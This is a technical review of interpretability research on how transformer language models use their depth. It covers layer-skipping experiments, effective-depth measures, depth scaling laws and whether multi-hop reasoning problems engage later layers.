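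The choice of replacement therefore matters. Skipping a layer replaces its update with zero. Using the update's average over many texts keeps the constant part and removes what is specific to the current text. Using the update from another text also keeps a realistic length, but adds information that is wrong for the current text. Rushing and Nanda found that replacing a head's output with zeros can change the length of the final state so much that the correct token's logit rises, even when the head was supporting that token. They recommend avoiding zeros or holding normalisation fixed, and warn that some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of putting models into such states.

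Removing several layers can even do less harm than removing one. *Accordion* (2026) studied a model that runs some of its layers a second time, and removed these repetitions singly and in threes. When the three repetitions were spread through the stack, removing them together did 96 to 103% as much harm as the three single removals added up, as expected if they worked independently. When the three were neighbours, the figure was only 15 to 33%.

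Backup would have had the opposite effect, since removing a layer together with its substitute should do more harm than the two separate removals combined. In a strict chain, where every step is useless without the others, removing all three repetitions would do exactly a third of the combined harm of removing each one separately. The measured figure was 15%, so removing all three did less than half as much harm as removing one did on average. The paper doesn't identify a cause, but the repetitions left in place may have done active harm when they received a state with a step missing.

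## Comparing models of different depth, size and training

Researchers compare separately trained models to learn how a model would differ if it had been trained with fewer layers, since removing layers from a trained model doesn't show this. Deeper models perform better. In a regression over 132 open base models, Csordás and colleagues found that the number of layers predicted benchmark scores even after they controlled for the widths of the residual stream and the MLPs. The added layers could be doing computation that a shallower model doesn't have enough layers for, or they could be spreading the same computation over more steps.

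### Predicting Qwen 2.5 14B from the 1.5B model

Csordás and colleagues tried to tell these apart by predicting the states of a deep model from those of a shallow one. They chose Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, with 48. The two models share a tokeniser, so their states line up token by token. With s_k for the small model's state after layer k and h_l for the large model's state after layer l, they trained a separate linear map f_kl for every pair of layers and measured its relative error:

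```
error(k, l) = | h_l - f_kl(s_k) | / | h_l |
```

If the large model used its extra layers for new computation, its states should be hard to predict from the small model's, and the number of predictable layers should be only about the number of layers in the small model. Instead, the plot of prediction errors showed a clear diagonal. Each layer of the large model was easiest to predict from the layer at the same relative depth in the small one, so layer 24 of 48 was best predicted from layer 14 of 28. This suggests that the large model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the small one.

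The diagonal is evidence against the idea that the first 28 layers of the large model repeat the small model's layers one by one and the last 20 add something new. It is weaker evidence against the idea that new computation is spread throughout the stack. Suppose that 1% of the squared length of a large-model state encodes something the small model never computes, and that the map predicts everything else perfectly. The relative error is then √0.01, or 0.1, which would look like a good match even though that 1% could hold the result of an extra reasoning step.

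Some of the diagonal would probably appear between any two competent language models, since both start from the input token and end with a prediction of the next one. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports a similar correspondence between model families. In one example, seven of the ten texts whose states are closest to a given text's in Gemma 2 9B (layer 20) are also among the ten closest in Llama 3.1 8B (layer 10).

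Different computations can also produce identical states. In models P and Q from the first section, P's layers are independent, while each layer in Q depends on the one before it. If Q has twenty layers instead of ten, its state after layer 10 equals P's after layer 5, and the two models' states match at every other equal relative depth. A linear map between these states has no error, even though P could run all its layers at once and Q must run its twenty in order.

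This problem also arises outside invented models. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show analytically that two-layer linear networks can have similar representations but compute different functions, or compute similar functions with different representations. They also find that networks which tolerate noise in their weights have much less freedom in how they represent a task, so the mismatch between representation and function may be milder in practice. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that two models can match on CKA while using different internal circuits.

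A stricter test is to insert the predicted state into the large model and run its remaining layers. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) did this for small and large models of the same family, mostly from middle layers. Linear maps did not recover the larger model's full performance, so they missed information that the larger model uses. Csordás and colleagues measured only the prediction error, and they tested only one pair of models because training the maps took 80 GPU-days. The 14B model also has about nine times as many parameters as the 1.5B model but only 1.7 times as many layers, so the two differ mostly in width.

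### Three thresholds for effective depth

Hu and colleagues compared more models, but with a single number for each. They measured twelve versions of Qwen 2.5 at four sizes: base models, instruction-tuned models, and "distilled" models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to write long chains of reasoning. Their three definitions of effective depth, which the first section introduced, mark where the update cosine turns positive, where the logit lens's KL divergence from the output has halved from its maximum, and where its top-five overlap with the output passes 0.3. On GSM8K, these points fall at the following relative depths:

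| Size | Layers | Version | Cosine | KL divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | base (Math) | 61% | 82% | 86% |
| 1.5B | 28 | instruct | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 1.5B | 28 | distilled | 61% | 7% | 86% |
| 7B | 28 | base (Math) | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| 7B | 28 | instruct | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 7B | 28 | distilled | 61% | 89% | 93% |
| 14B | 48 | base | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| 14B | 48 | instruct | 69% | 88% | 96% |
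| 14B | 48 | distilled | 65% | 83% | 94% |
| 32B | 64 | base | 73% | 91% | 94% |
| 32B | 64 | instruct | 73% | 92% | 95% |
| 32B | 64 | distilled | 67% | 88% | 92% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the effective share of the stack stays about the same as models grow, that reasoning models don't use more of it, and that all of these models leave depth unused. The last conclusion depends heavily on how effective depth is defined. For the 32B base model, the cosine leaves 17 of 64 layers above the threshold, while the overlap leaves only four, which makes almost the whole stack effective.

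Two results in the table look like artifacts of the measure. The distilled 1.5B model's KL divergence drops below half its maximum at layer 2 on GSM8K, but at 75% of the depth on HellaSwag and 89% on AIME24, a set of competition maths problems. A threshold based on the maximum is fragile because one very high early value can put all the later layers below it. If the divergence were 20 at the first layer and 9 from the second to the twentieth, the effective depth would be 2, even though the prediction hardly changed over those nineteen layers. The 7B base model reaches the cosine threshold at 43% of the depth on GSM8K and 61% on the other two sets. If the average cosine hovers around zero, a tiny change could make it cross the threshold early. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, especially the two based on the logit lens, show some instability.

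The base models differ in training as well as size, because the 1.5B and 7B models are Qwen2.5-Math, a version specialised in mathematics, while the larger two are general models. The instruct models avoid this problem. Their KL threshold rises from 82% to 93% between 1.5B and 7B, but depth can't explain the rise because both models have 28 layers. The threshold then barely changes between 28 and 64 layers.

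Even if the cosine flips sign at the same relative depth in every model, that wouldn't show whether deeper models compute anything new. If the flip comes about 70% of the way through the stack, a 28-layer model has some 20 layers before it and a 64-layer model some 45. The 25 extra layers could be making the same changes in smaller steps or building features that the smaller model lacks, and the flip would occur at the same relative depth in either case.

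The result for reasoning models is more convincing, since each distilled model has the same architecture as its base model and the thresholds mostly changed little, sometimes falling. But distillation is fine-tuning, which may be too weak to change how a model uses its layers. When Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic for 10,000 steps, closer inspection of individual examples showed mostly marginal changes in its use of depth.

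### How loss falls with depth

If extra layers mostly repeat what others do, loss should improve with depth in a particular way. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, split the usual scaling law, which relates loss to a model's parameter count and training data, into separate terms for width and depth. With m for the width of the residual stream and D for the number of training tokens, their fit is

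```
loss = c_m / m^0.98  +  c_L / L^1.2  +  c_D / D^0.30  +  minimum loss
```

The depth exponent has a standard error of 0.3, so it is compatible with 1, which would mean that doubling the number of layers halves the depth term. Leaving out the first and last layers, which behave differently, gives 1.1 ± 0.2. The fit uses 203 losses reconstructed from DeepMind's Chinchilla models, after the researchers excluded the 40 highest, most of which come from early in training. The fitted losses are within 0.4% of the real ones on average, including on held-out data.

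A good overall fit doesn't guarantee that the depth term is right. In the Chinchilla models, depth grows roughly as m^0.67, so a term in 1/L^1.2 behaves like 1/m^0.8, which is hard to distinguish from the width term. When Liu and colleagues refitted the law to 200 random resamples of the data, the depth exponent also averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a range that excludes the original estimate of 1.2. This may be because many combinations of width and depth terms fit almost equally well, so the result depends on where the optimiser starts and stops.

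The number of parameters N is roughly proportional to m²L. If both exponents are 1, the law therefore predicts that the loss for a given N is lowest when depth is proportional to width. Both terms then shrink as N^(-1/3), which is close to the exponent of 0.34 that the original Chinchilla study found for model size.

### Averaging, small steps or composition

Liu and colleagues consider three ways in which depth could lower loss. In "compositional assembly", each layer builds more abstract features from the previous layer's. In "procedural assembly", the layers approximate a smooth path in small steps, and adding layers makes the approximation more accurate. In "ensemble averaging", every layer makes a noisy estimate of the whole change, and averaging over more layers reduces the noise.

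On two million tokens of web text, the first and last layers of Pythia 410M turn the state by nearly 90 degrees, and most middle layers turn it by similar small angles. Only 0.4% of tokens stop changing in the middle of the stack. Those that were checked were the first tokens of documents, which carry massive activations in other models. In deeper Pythia models, the average turn per middle layer is smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Qwen 2.5 and OPT models gave broadly similar results.

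This counts against a strict form of composition, in which easy tokens would be finished early and deeper models would add new layers on top of the same lower ones. To separate the other two possibilities, Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks without attention to imitate a 128-layer "teacher" network. The students had 6 to 48 layers. If all the teacher's layers share the same weights, its state follows a smooth path, and if each has its own random weights, the path is jagged. The expected exponents follow from how errors add up when they are independent across layers:

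```
small steps:  error per layer ~ 1/L^2,  total ~ sqrt(L)/L^2 = 1/L^1.5,  loss ~ 1/L^3
averaging:    error per layer ~ 1/L,    total ~ sqrt(L)/L   = 1/L^0.5,  loss ~ 1/L
```

The loss scales with the square of the total error because the students are close to a minimum. The exponent stayed near 1 for students of the jagged teacher, but for students of the smooth teacher it rose from about 1 to 3 as the teacher's output distributions became less sharply peaked. Liu and colleagues favour ensemble averaging because language models, like the students of the jagged teacher, have an exponent near 1 and large angles between neighbouring updates.

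The toy experiments don't fully rule out small steps or composition as explanations. The exponent of 1 with the smooth teacher is attributed to unfinished training, because sharply peaked targets take longer to learn. But real next-token distributions are often sharply peaked too, so small steps with imperfect training could give the same law. The experiments also included no compositional teacher, so they don't show which exponent composition would produce. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) notes that the similarity between layers remains unexplained, and investigates attention, which the toy networks leave out, as a possible cause.

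Evidence about what individual layers do fits averaging less well. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring updates in Llama 3 and several other models partly oppose each other, whereas estimates of the same change should tend to point the same way. Kim and Lim's interaction terms between neighbouring layers grow during training, although members of an ensemble shouldn't depend on each other's output. Replacing the middle layers of Llama 2 7B with copies of the centre layer did more damage than skipping them, which is hard to explain if they all do the same job.

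Liu and colleagues allow for a weaker form of composition, in which groups of layers have different functions and averaging happens within each group. In their example, Pythia 12B completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They corrupted the name in the prompt and then restored single states from an uncorrupted run. Restoring a state in either of two groups of layers could bring the answer back. The earlier group seems to recall facts about the Space Needle, and the later one seems to extract the city. Adding layers would enlarge these groups without adding new ones. This account is more plausible than pure averaging, but if it is right, the inverse law alone is weak evidence of how many dependent stages a model has.

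### Training models that differ only in depth

Released models of different depth usually also differ in width, and sometimes in training data. To remove these differences, Muhtar and colleagues trained four pre-norm models from scratch, all with a width of 2,048 and on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text, and chose the best learning rate for each. As in the weight-decay experiment, a layer counts as useful if it fails the linear-replacement test at the 10% threshold.

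| Layers | Parameters | Useful layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 13.47 |

Adding twenty layers thus gives six more useful layers and lowers perplexity by less than 2%. These runs also roughly test the inverse depth law. At a fixed width and amount of data, the law predicts equal drops in loss from 12 to 16 layers and from 16 to 24, then half as much from 24 to 32. The measured drops in log perplexity are 0.005, 0.009 and 0.004. The last two are close to the predicted ratio, but the first is smaller than predicted. One run per depth is too few to expect much closer agreement.

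The count of useful layers is harder to interpret because it can't distinguish wasted layers from work spread thinly across layers. If a deep model divides the same nonlinear work among more layers, each layer does less, and more of them fall below a fixed threshold even though none is idle. In the 32-layer model, raising the threshold from 5% to 20% lowers the useful share from 72% to 44%, a difference of nine layers. This conflicts with Muhtar and colleagues' defense of the 10% threshold, which is that layers are either clearly useful or clearly redundant, with few in between.

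The same study used two other scores. The causal score is the average relative change in later layers' updates when one layer is skipped, as in Csordás and colleagues' experiments. The permutation score is the average relative change in loss when two layers are swapped. Both scores were lower in deeper models, but the formula for the causal score divides by the square root of the number of layers. Even if the average effect of skipping a layer stayed the same, the score would fall by 39% between 12 layers and 32.

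Muhtar and colleagues connect the decline to the growing variance of the residual stream, the mechanism behind the curse of depth, and propose that sparsity counteracts it. They use the word broadly, for anything that makes a model use fewer weights or connections. Beyond weight decay, they tested these changes on shallower models:

- **Longer training texts**, which concentrate attention on a smaller share of positions. Going from 256 to 2,048 tokens raised the useful share of layers from 69% to 81%. At 8,192 tokens it was back to 75%.
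- **Grouped-query attention**, in which several attention heads share part of their computation. The share rose from 81% to 87%.
- **Mixture of experts**, which replaces each MLP with many and uses only a few for any token. A model with 7 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active at a time, had a share of 94%, compared with 81% for an ordinary model with 1 billion.

In each case variance fell as the useful share rose, except at the longest texts, where variance kept falling but the share stopped rising. Strong weight decay also lowered variance without raising the share, so low variance alone can't be enough to make layers useful. The mixture-of-experts model also has seven times as many parameters in total, which could change its layers for other reasons.

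Increasing a model's depth from 16 to 32 layers without adding parameters lowered its average accuracy on two question-answering tests by half a point and reduced the share of useful layers from 75% to 53%. With longer texts, stronger weight decay, grouped-query attention and mixture of experts, the 32-layer model's share returned to 75% and its average accuracy reached 44.1%, more than four points above the 16-layer model's. Unused layers are therefore unlikely to be an unavoidable consequence of depth.

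### Architecture and training procedure

*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility more directly by trading width for depth in ten architectures. Each model had about 400 million parameters, and the shapes ranged from wide with 16 layers to very narrow with 70. Standard pre-norm models got worse as they became deeper, which agrees with the half-point drop in accuracy. Two designs that change the residual connection got better with depth. Hyper-connections keep several residual streams and mix them with learned weights. Full attention residuals give each sublayer a learned weighted combination of all earlier outputs instead of their plain sum.

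| Architecture | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Strong causal effects | Strong order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 | about 1% | about 8% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | about 7% | about 35% |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | about 16% | about 46% |

The last two columns come from the 32-layer models and leave out the first quarter of the layers, which matter in almost every architecture. They give the share of layer pairs in which skipping the earlier layer changes the later layer's update by more than 45%, and the share in which swapping the two layers changes the loss by more than 15%. Both improved designs kept getting better with depth, up to 70 layers. The extra computation that deeper models need for the same number of parameters can't explain these gains, since the pre-norm models also used more computation and got worse.

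Hyper-connections also show that deleting single layers can be a misleading test of whether a model makes good use of its depth. When Wang and colleagues removed one layer at a time, the hyper-connection model looked much like the pre-norm one, in that removing the first layer did great damage and removing most later layers did little. Yet the hyper-connection model clearly benefited from being deeper.

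Training can change how a model uses its layers even when the architecture stays the same. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* compares models trained at full depth from the start with models that began shallow and grew by repeatedly copying four layers from the middle and inserting the copies there. At 1.7 billion parameters, the ordinary model and the better of two grown models both had a loss of 1.96, but the grown model scored 18.6% on maths word problems and the ordinary one 13.8%. On a task that required tracking the values of variables, predictions read out with a tuned lens nearly reached their final accuracy by layer 18 in the ordinary model, but kept improving up to the last layer in the grown models.

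The grown models also tolerated swaps of whole blocks of layers better than the ordinary model did. Muhtar et al. and Wang et al. treat such tolerance as a sign that layers are redundant, but the grown models also used their late layers more. Permutation scores are therefore unreliable for measuring how well a model uses its depth, at least when comparing models trained differently.

These experiments support the finding from Llama and Qwen that the later layers of standard pre-norm models contribute relatively little, since the same pattern appears when researchers control width, data and learning rate. They weaken the broader inference that language modelling can't benefit from more depth. But the controlled models are small, and not all the improvements hold in larger ones. At 1.6 billion parameters, deeper models still did better with full attention residuals, but hyper-connections no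 longer showed a clear benefit.

Newer released systems are moving away from the standard design. Wang and colleagues list Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 among the models with related residual connections. But the less resource-intensive variants of the two successful designs did not improve steadily with depth as the full versions did. With eight block boundaries, as in Kimi K3, block attention residuals, which let layers select only among summed blocks of earlier outputs, did best at 20 layers. In the 32-layer version, the first eight layers put almost no weight on the running sum of new outputs and in effect kept taking the embedding as their input.

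## Testing whether harder problems use more layers

Late layers that contribute little on ordinary text could still matter for problems that take many steps. To test this, researchers give the same model problems of varying difficulty and check whether harder problems use later layers.

### Why longer chains should reach higher layers

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model normally has to retrieve John Lennon before it can retrieve Yoko Ono. Within one forward pass, information never moves from a higher layer to a lower one, so the sublayer that retrieves Yoko Ono must come after the one that retrieves John Lennon. This holds even if the two retrievals happen at different positions in the text, because attention reads only the output of lower layers. With each additional retrieval, or "hop", the model should therefore retrieve the answer higher in the stack.

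A model can get around this limit by writing out its intermediate results, since every new token starts again at the bottom layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps, and calculates upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. These bounds describe what the architecture allows, and a trained model may use much less serial depth.

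The prediction can also fail when a model answers in a single pass. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" in training, or it may guess a common answer. In either case, it can answer without recalling her birth year or which country hosted the Games that year.

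Some chains can also be worked out in parallel. A model could combine eight family relations one by one, in seven steps, or it could combine neighbouring pairs, then pairs of the results, and finish in three rounds. With the second method, going from two relations to ten adds only three rounds.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, prove that some sets of relations don't allow such shortcuts. If the attention pattern doesn't depend on the person or thing the question starts from, the number of layers L needed for k hops is, in the worst case,

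```
L >= k / (8 * p * d * H)
```

where p is the number of bits per coordinate, d the length of the state and H the number of attention heads. The required depth thus grows in proportion to k. But for the smallest GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, the divisor is about 1.2 million, so the theorem doesn't rule out that a single layer could handle ten hops. Whether real models need more layers for longer chains is an empirical question.

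### Residual erasure

In a calculation with several steps, the numbers for the last step should stay relevant the longest, because the model can't use them until it has finished the earlier steps. Csordás and colleagues tested this by erasing the state of one token t after one layer l. They replaced it with the average state at that layer and left all other positions unchanged:

```
h'_l(t) = average of h_l over many tokens and problems
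h'_l(i) = h_l(i)  for every other position i
effect  = max over answer tokens of |p - p'|
```

If erasing a token after layer 10 changes the answer but erasing it after layer 20 does not, the answer does not depend on anything the layers above 20 read from that position. Csordás and colleagues also used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each state contributes to the answer by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral state to the actual one.

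On an arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered about equally by both measures until the middle of the model, and very little after that. The numbers for later steps did not stay relevant any longer than the others. The results were less clear for a two-hop question, but the second half of the model again seemed to do nothing useful with the question's tokens. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same results. Qwen 3 models used the tokens up to a higher layer, but this layer did not depend on the step either.

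Csordás and colleagues conclude that the models don't build later steps on the results of earlier ones. But erasure shows when information last leaves its original position, which may be well before the model uses it. If attention had copied every number to the answer position by layer 16, later layers could still work through the steps in order there, and erasing the original tokens in those layers would have no effect. The result is therefore evidence against a model that fetches each number only at the step that uses it, but not against every kind of sequential computation.

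### The depth score

To test more than a few examples, Csordás and colleagues reduced the effects of skipping layers to one number per problem set. They repeated their test of how skipping a layer affects later tokens, this time splitting the text at several points in the answer. The average effect on later layers is the importance e_l of the skipped layer. The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by importance:

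```
depth score = ( sum over l of l * e_l ) / ( sum over l of e_l )
```

In a model with four layers, it works like this:

| Importance of layers 1 to 4 | Calculation | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 2, 0 | (4 + 6) / 4 | 2.5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 1 | (2 + 6 + 4) / 4 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | (2 + 4 + 6 + 8) / 8 | 2.5 |

The score rises when importance moves to higher layers. If a harder problem changes the importance of four layers from 0, 2, 2, 0 to 2, 2, 2, 2, the model uses twice as many layers but the score stays the same.

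Csordás and colleagues computed the score for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain together up to four facts. They used 20 random examples per level. The score did not increase with difficulty or number of hops in Llama 3.1 or Qwen 3, even when they measured importance by the effect on output probabilities instead. Hu and colleagues also found that their three thresholds changed little between easy and hard tasks.

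The depth score could miss a real effect, though. It counts only effects on later tokens, so it leaves out any steps that a model carries out at one position to predict the next token. MATH levels are also a loose measure of how many dependent steps a single pass requires, since a hard problem can have a long solution in which each token is fairly easy to predict. The examples were random, so they probably included questions that the models couldn't answer, for which there may have been no completed chain of steps to detect.

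### Two-hop recall in sequence

Other experiments do find intermediate results in the expected order. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions like the one about "Imagine", where John Lennon is the "bridge entity" that connects the two facts. They removed questions that a model could still answer without the song's name or without the words "the performer of", since the model would not need both hops to answer them.

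To read the states, they used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a state into a separate prompt and lets the model describe what the state represents. They looked for the bridge entity at the last token of "Imagine" and for the answer at the last token of the question. These are the average layers at which each first became readable when the model answered correctly:

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity | Answer |
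|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The method found the bridge entity in only 46 to 75% of these cases, so the two averages don't cover exactly the same questions. But the order was the same in all six models. Biran and colleagues also found signs of information moving from the song's position to the last token. Part of the evidence came from blocking attention between the two positions and checking whether the answer changed.

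These results can be reconciled with Csordás and colleagues'. In every model, the answer was readable by about the middle layer, so a model can complete two dependent steps without needing the question's tokens in the second half of its layers. In Llama 3 70B, the second hop came less than four layers after the first. If each extra hop adds so few layers in an 80-layer model, a weighted average over all layers would barely change, and 20 examples might be too few to detect the difference.

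Biran and colleagues suggest that models sometimes fail because the first hop finishes too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the second fact. To test this, they took a state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer of the same prompt and ran the model on from there. This "back-patching" produced the right answer in 32 to 66% of the cases where a model knew both facts but had failed to combine them. A case counted as a success if any choice of layers worked, and a 32-layer model offers 496 ways to move a state to a lower layer, so some successes may be lucky. Still, the results fit the idea that the model needed another pass through its lower layers.

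The steps of longer questions appear in layer order less often. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied MQuAKE questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly and for which Patchscopes could read both the first bridge entity and the final answer. The answer was readable at an earlier layer than the bridge entity in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention layers pick out the relevant one. These questions are exceptions to the account in *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey, which describes multi-step reasoning as "an internal chain-of-thought spread across their depth".

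Some of these early answers may be noise. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes can output a common country or city by chance when applied to early layers. On average, the answer to a four-hop question appeared 1.4 layers before the first bridge entity, and filtering out dubious readings reduced this gap to 0.2 or 0.8 layers, depending on the filter. Corrupting the states at the last tokens also affected Llama's answers much less than corrupting those at the subject of the question, so the early answer may have little influence. But if many long MQuAKE questions don't require their hops in order, a depth score that stays flat on MQuAKE is weak evidence about how models handle questions that do.

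Four hops may also be too many for most models. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models without written reasoning on questions designed to be hard to guess or memorise, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions correctly when the numbers from 1 to 300 were added after the question as filler, but only 46% and 18% without them. Filler gives a model more positions to compute at but no additional layers, so depth isn't the only constraint.

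### Family stories with 2 to 10 hops

Curth and colleagues designed a test that better controls both difficulty and where the computation happens. The model reads a story describing a chain of 2 to 10 family relations, then completes a sentence about it. In a two-hop example, the story is "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth." and the model has to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The answer is always one of 14 single-token words, such as "daughter", so the model has to produce it in one pass. They tested 29 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, with 120 million to 14 billion parameters, on 100 stories for each number of hops.

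With the logit lens, family words became highly probable about two-thirds of the way through the layers in every model. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for easy and hard stories. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it rose several layers earlier for easy stories. This difference may be exaggerated, because the models were less accurate on hard stories and a curve that stays low can appear to start rising later. But the total probability of all family words also rose earlier for easy stories, and that measure doesn't depend on which relation the model picks.

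The last layers often undid some of this progress. In almost all models, the probability of family words dipped near the top and the decoded distribution became less certain. Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-hop stories at intermediate layers but only 10% at the final layer, where its top token was often a blank made of underscores. Curth and colleagues suspect this is partly because they didn't use the chat format the model was trained on. A measure based on when a state matches the final output would count these last layers as work on a hard problem, although they made the answer worse.

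To follow information between tokens, Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story so that the model's answer changed too. They then ran the changed story with a single state copied from the original, and measured how much of the original answer came back:

```
lead     = logit of original answer - logit of new answer
recovery = (lead after patching - lead in changed story)
           / (lead in original story - lead in changed story)
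```

If the lead is 4 in the original story, −2 in the changed story and 1 after patching, recovery is 0.5. Recovery falls at the changed word once the information has moved to other tokens, and rises at the last token as the information arrives there.

For longer chains, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer. It also reached the last token earlier, which Curth and colleagues interpret as leaving more layers to refine the answer, but this earlier arrival did not appear in stories with more varied relations. The main patching stories contained only brothers and sisters before the change, and one parent, uncle or aunt after it. A model could answer most of these by checking whether the list contains anything other than siblings, whatever its length. The patching results for pretrained models therefore show that longer stories change the layers at which information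 moves, but they are weak evidence of longer chains of reasoning.

The update measures were no clearer. In pretrained models, relative updates were slightly larger for longer chains in some middle and late layers when averaged over all tokens, but not at the last token, where the model has to produce the answer.

### The effect of finetuning on family stories

Curth and colleagues also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. They either updated all the weights or used LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices, and applied it only to the attention sublayers. Both versions learned the task, but they used their layers differently.

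In the fully finetuned models, accuracy on harder stories rose at later layers, especially in the larger models. Information about the first relation in the story was the last to reach the final token, as one would expect if the model passed a running result from one relation to the next. These models did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, and Curth and colleagues suggest that they had no layers left for the extra steps. Another possible reason is severe damage from the training, which raised the models' perplexity on Wikipedia text from between 9 and 24 to over 1,000.

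The LoRA models mostly kept their general language ability and handled the longer stories without losing accuracy. The logit lens showed that they solved stories of every length at about the same depth, but patching showed that they started moving information earlier and finished later when the chain was longer. The depth score can miss this kind of change because it extends the work in both directions. The stories cover only three generations, so the longest ones contain many siblings and may allow shortcuts, which could help explain how the LoRA models solved them at the same depth.

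### Why the studies disagree

Llama 3.1 8B showed no effect of difficulty in Csordás and colleagues' depth score but did in Curth and colleagues' logit-lens results, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. Curth and colleagues attribute it to the earlier tests' loose definitions of difficulty and their averages over many tokens. If 10 of the 200 tokens in a solution need eight more layers than usual, the average over the solution rises by only 0.4 layers. Gupta and colleagues found with the tuned lens that easier tokens tend to settle earlier, so the mix of words in an answer could easily shift the average by more than that.

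This explanation fits Hu and colleagues' results better than those of Csordás and colleagues, whose depth score starts from the largest effect over tokens. Their results more likely arise because the score ignores the computation a model does at a position to predict the next token, which is the computation a one-token answer isolates.

*Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) uses a search method called CoLa to build a custom stack for each input by skipping or repeating a pretrained model's layers. On harder tasks, the selected layers were spread more evenly over the stack, particularly in a model with 8 billion parameters. This suggests that difficulty affects which layers are useful when a search can rearrange them, but the model may not use them in the same way on an ordinary run.

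### Models trained from scratch

Models that learn a multi-step task from the beginning give the clearest evidence that longer chains use more layers. Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on invented facts, such as who is whose instructor, and on questions that chain two, three or four of them. They then varied the number of layers and tested the models on new questions:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
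|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

In a 12-layer model trained on four-hop questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the state at the last token with the state from a question that differed in only one intermediate person. Changing the first person had the most effect at layer 1, and changing the second mattered mainly at layers 2 and 3. The third and fourth mattered in later layers. The model still depended on the fourth relation word at layer 4, so it had not collected all the words of the question at the start.

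With 500 people and 20 relations, the models needed 20,000 questions to learn two-hop chains, 200,000 for three hops and 2 million for four. Training on easier questions first reduced the number needed for four hops to 100,000. Ordinary text may contain too few suitable examples for a pretrained model to learn long chains, even if the model has enough layers.

Csordás and colleagues also trained models from scratch on the arithmetic part of DeepMind Math, a set of generated maths problems. They compared a standard transformer with MoEUT, which runs the same group of layers repeatedly and uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. They also trained versions to predict only the answers, since the numbers in a question are mostly unpredictable and a model may use layers to estimate their probabilities.

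When measured with residual erasure, all of these models used more depth for later steps of a calculation, unlike the pretrained Llama models. The standard transformer used many more of its layers when trained to predict only the answers, not the questions. MoEUT used many of its layers with either kind of training, though the effect was stronger with answers only. Csordás and colleagues checked only four problems by hand, and all the models got one of them wrong, so this is suggestive at best. Using more layers also didn't guarantee better answers. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT got 36% right and the standard transformer 41% when trained on whole problems. When trained on answers only, they got 63% and 48%.

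Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* why sharing layers could help. They taught an 8-layer transformer a large set of invented facts, but used only some of those facts in two-hop training questions. The model had formed the bridge entity by layer 5 and carried out the second hop in later layers. It could answer a new question if it had already used the second fact in other two-hop questions, but not if it had seen that fact only by itself, however long they trained it.

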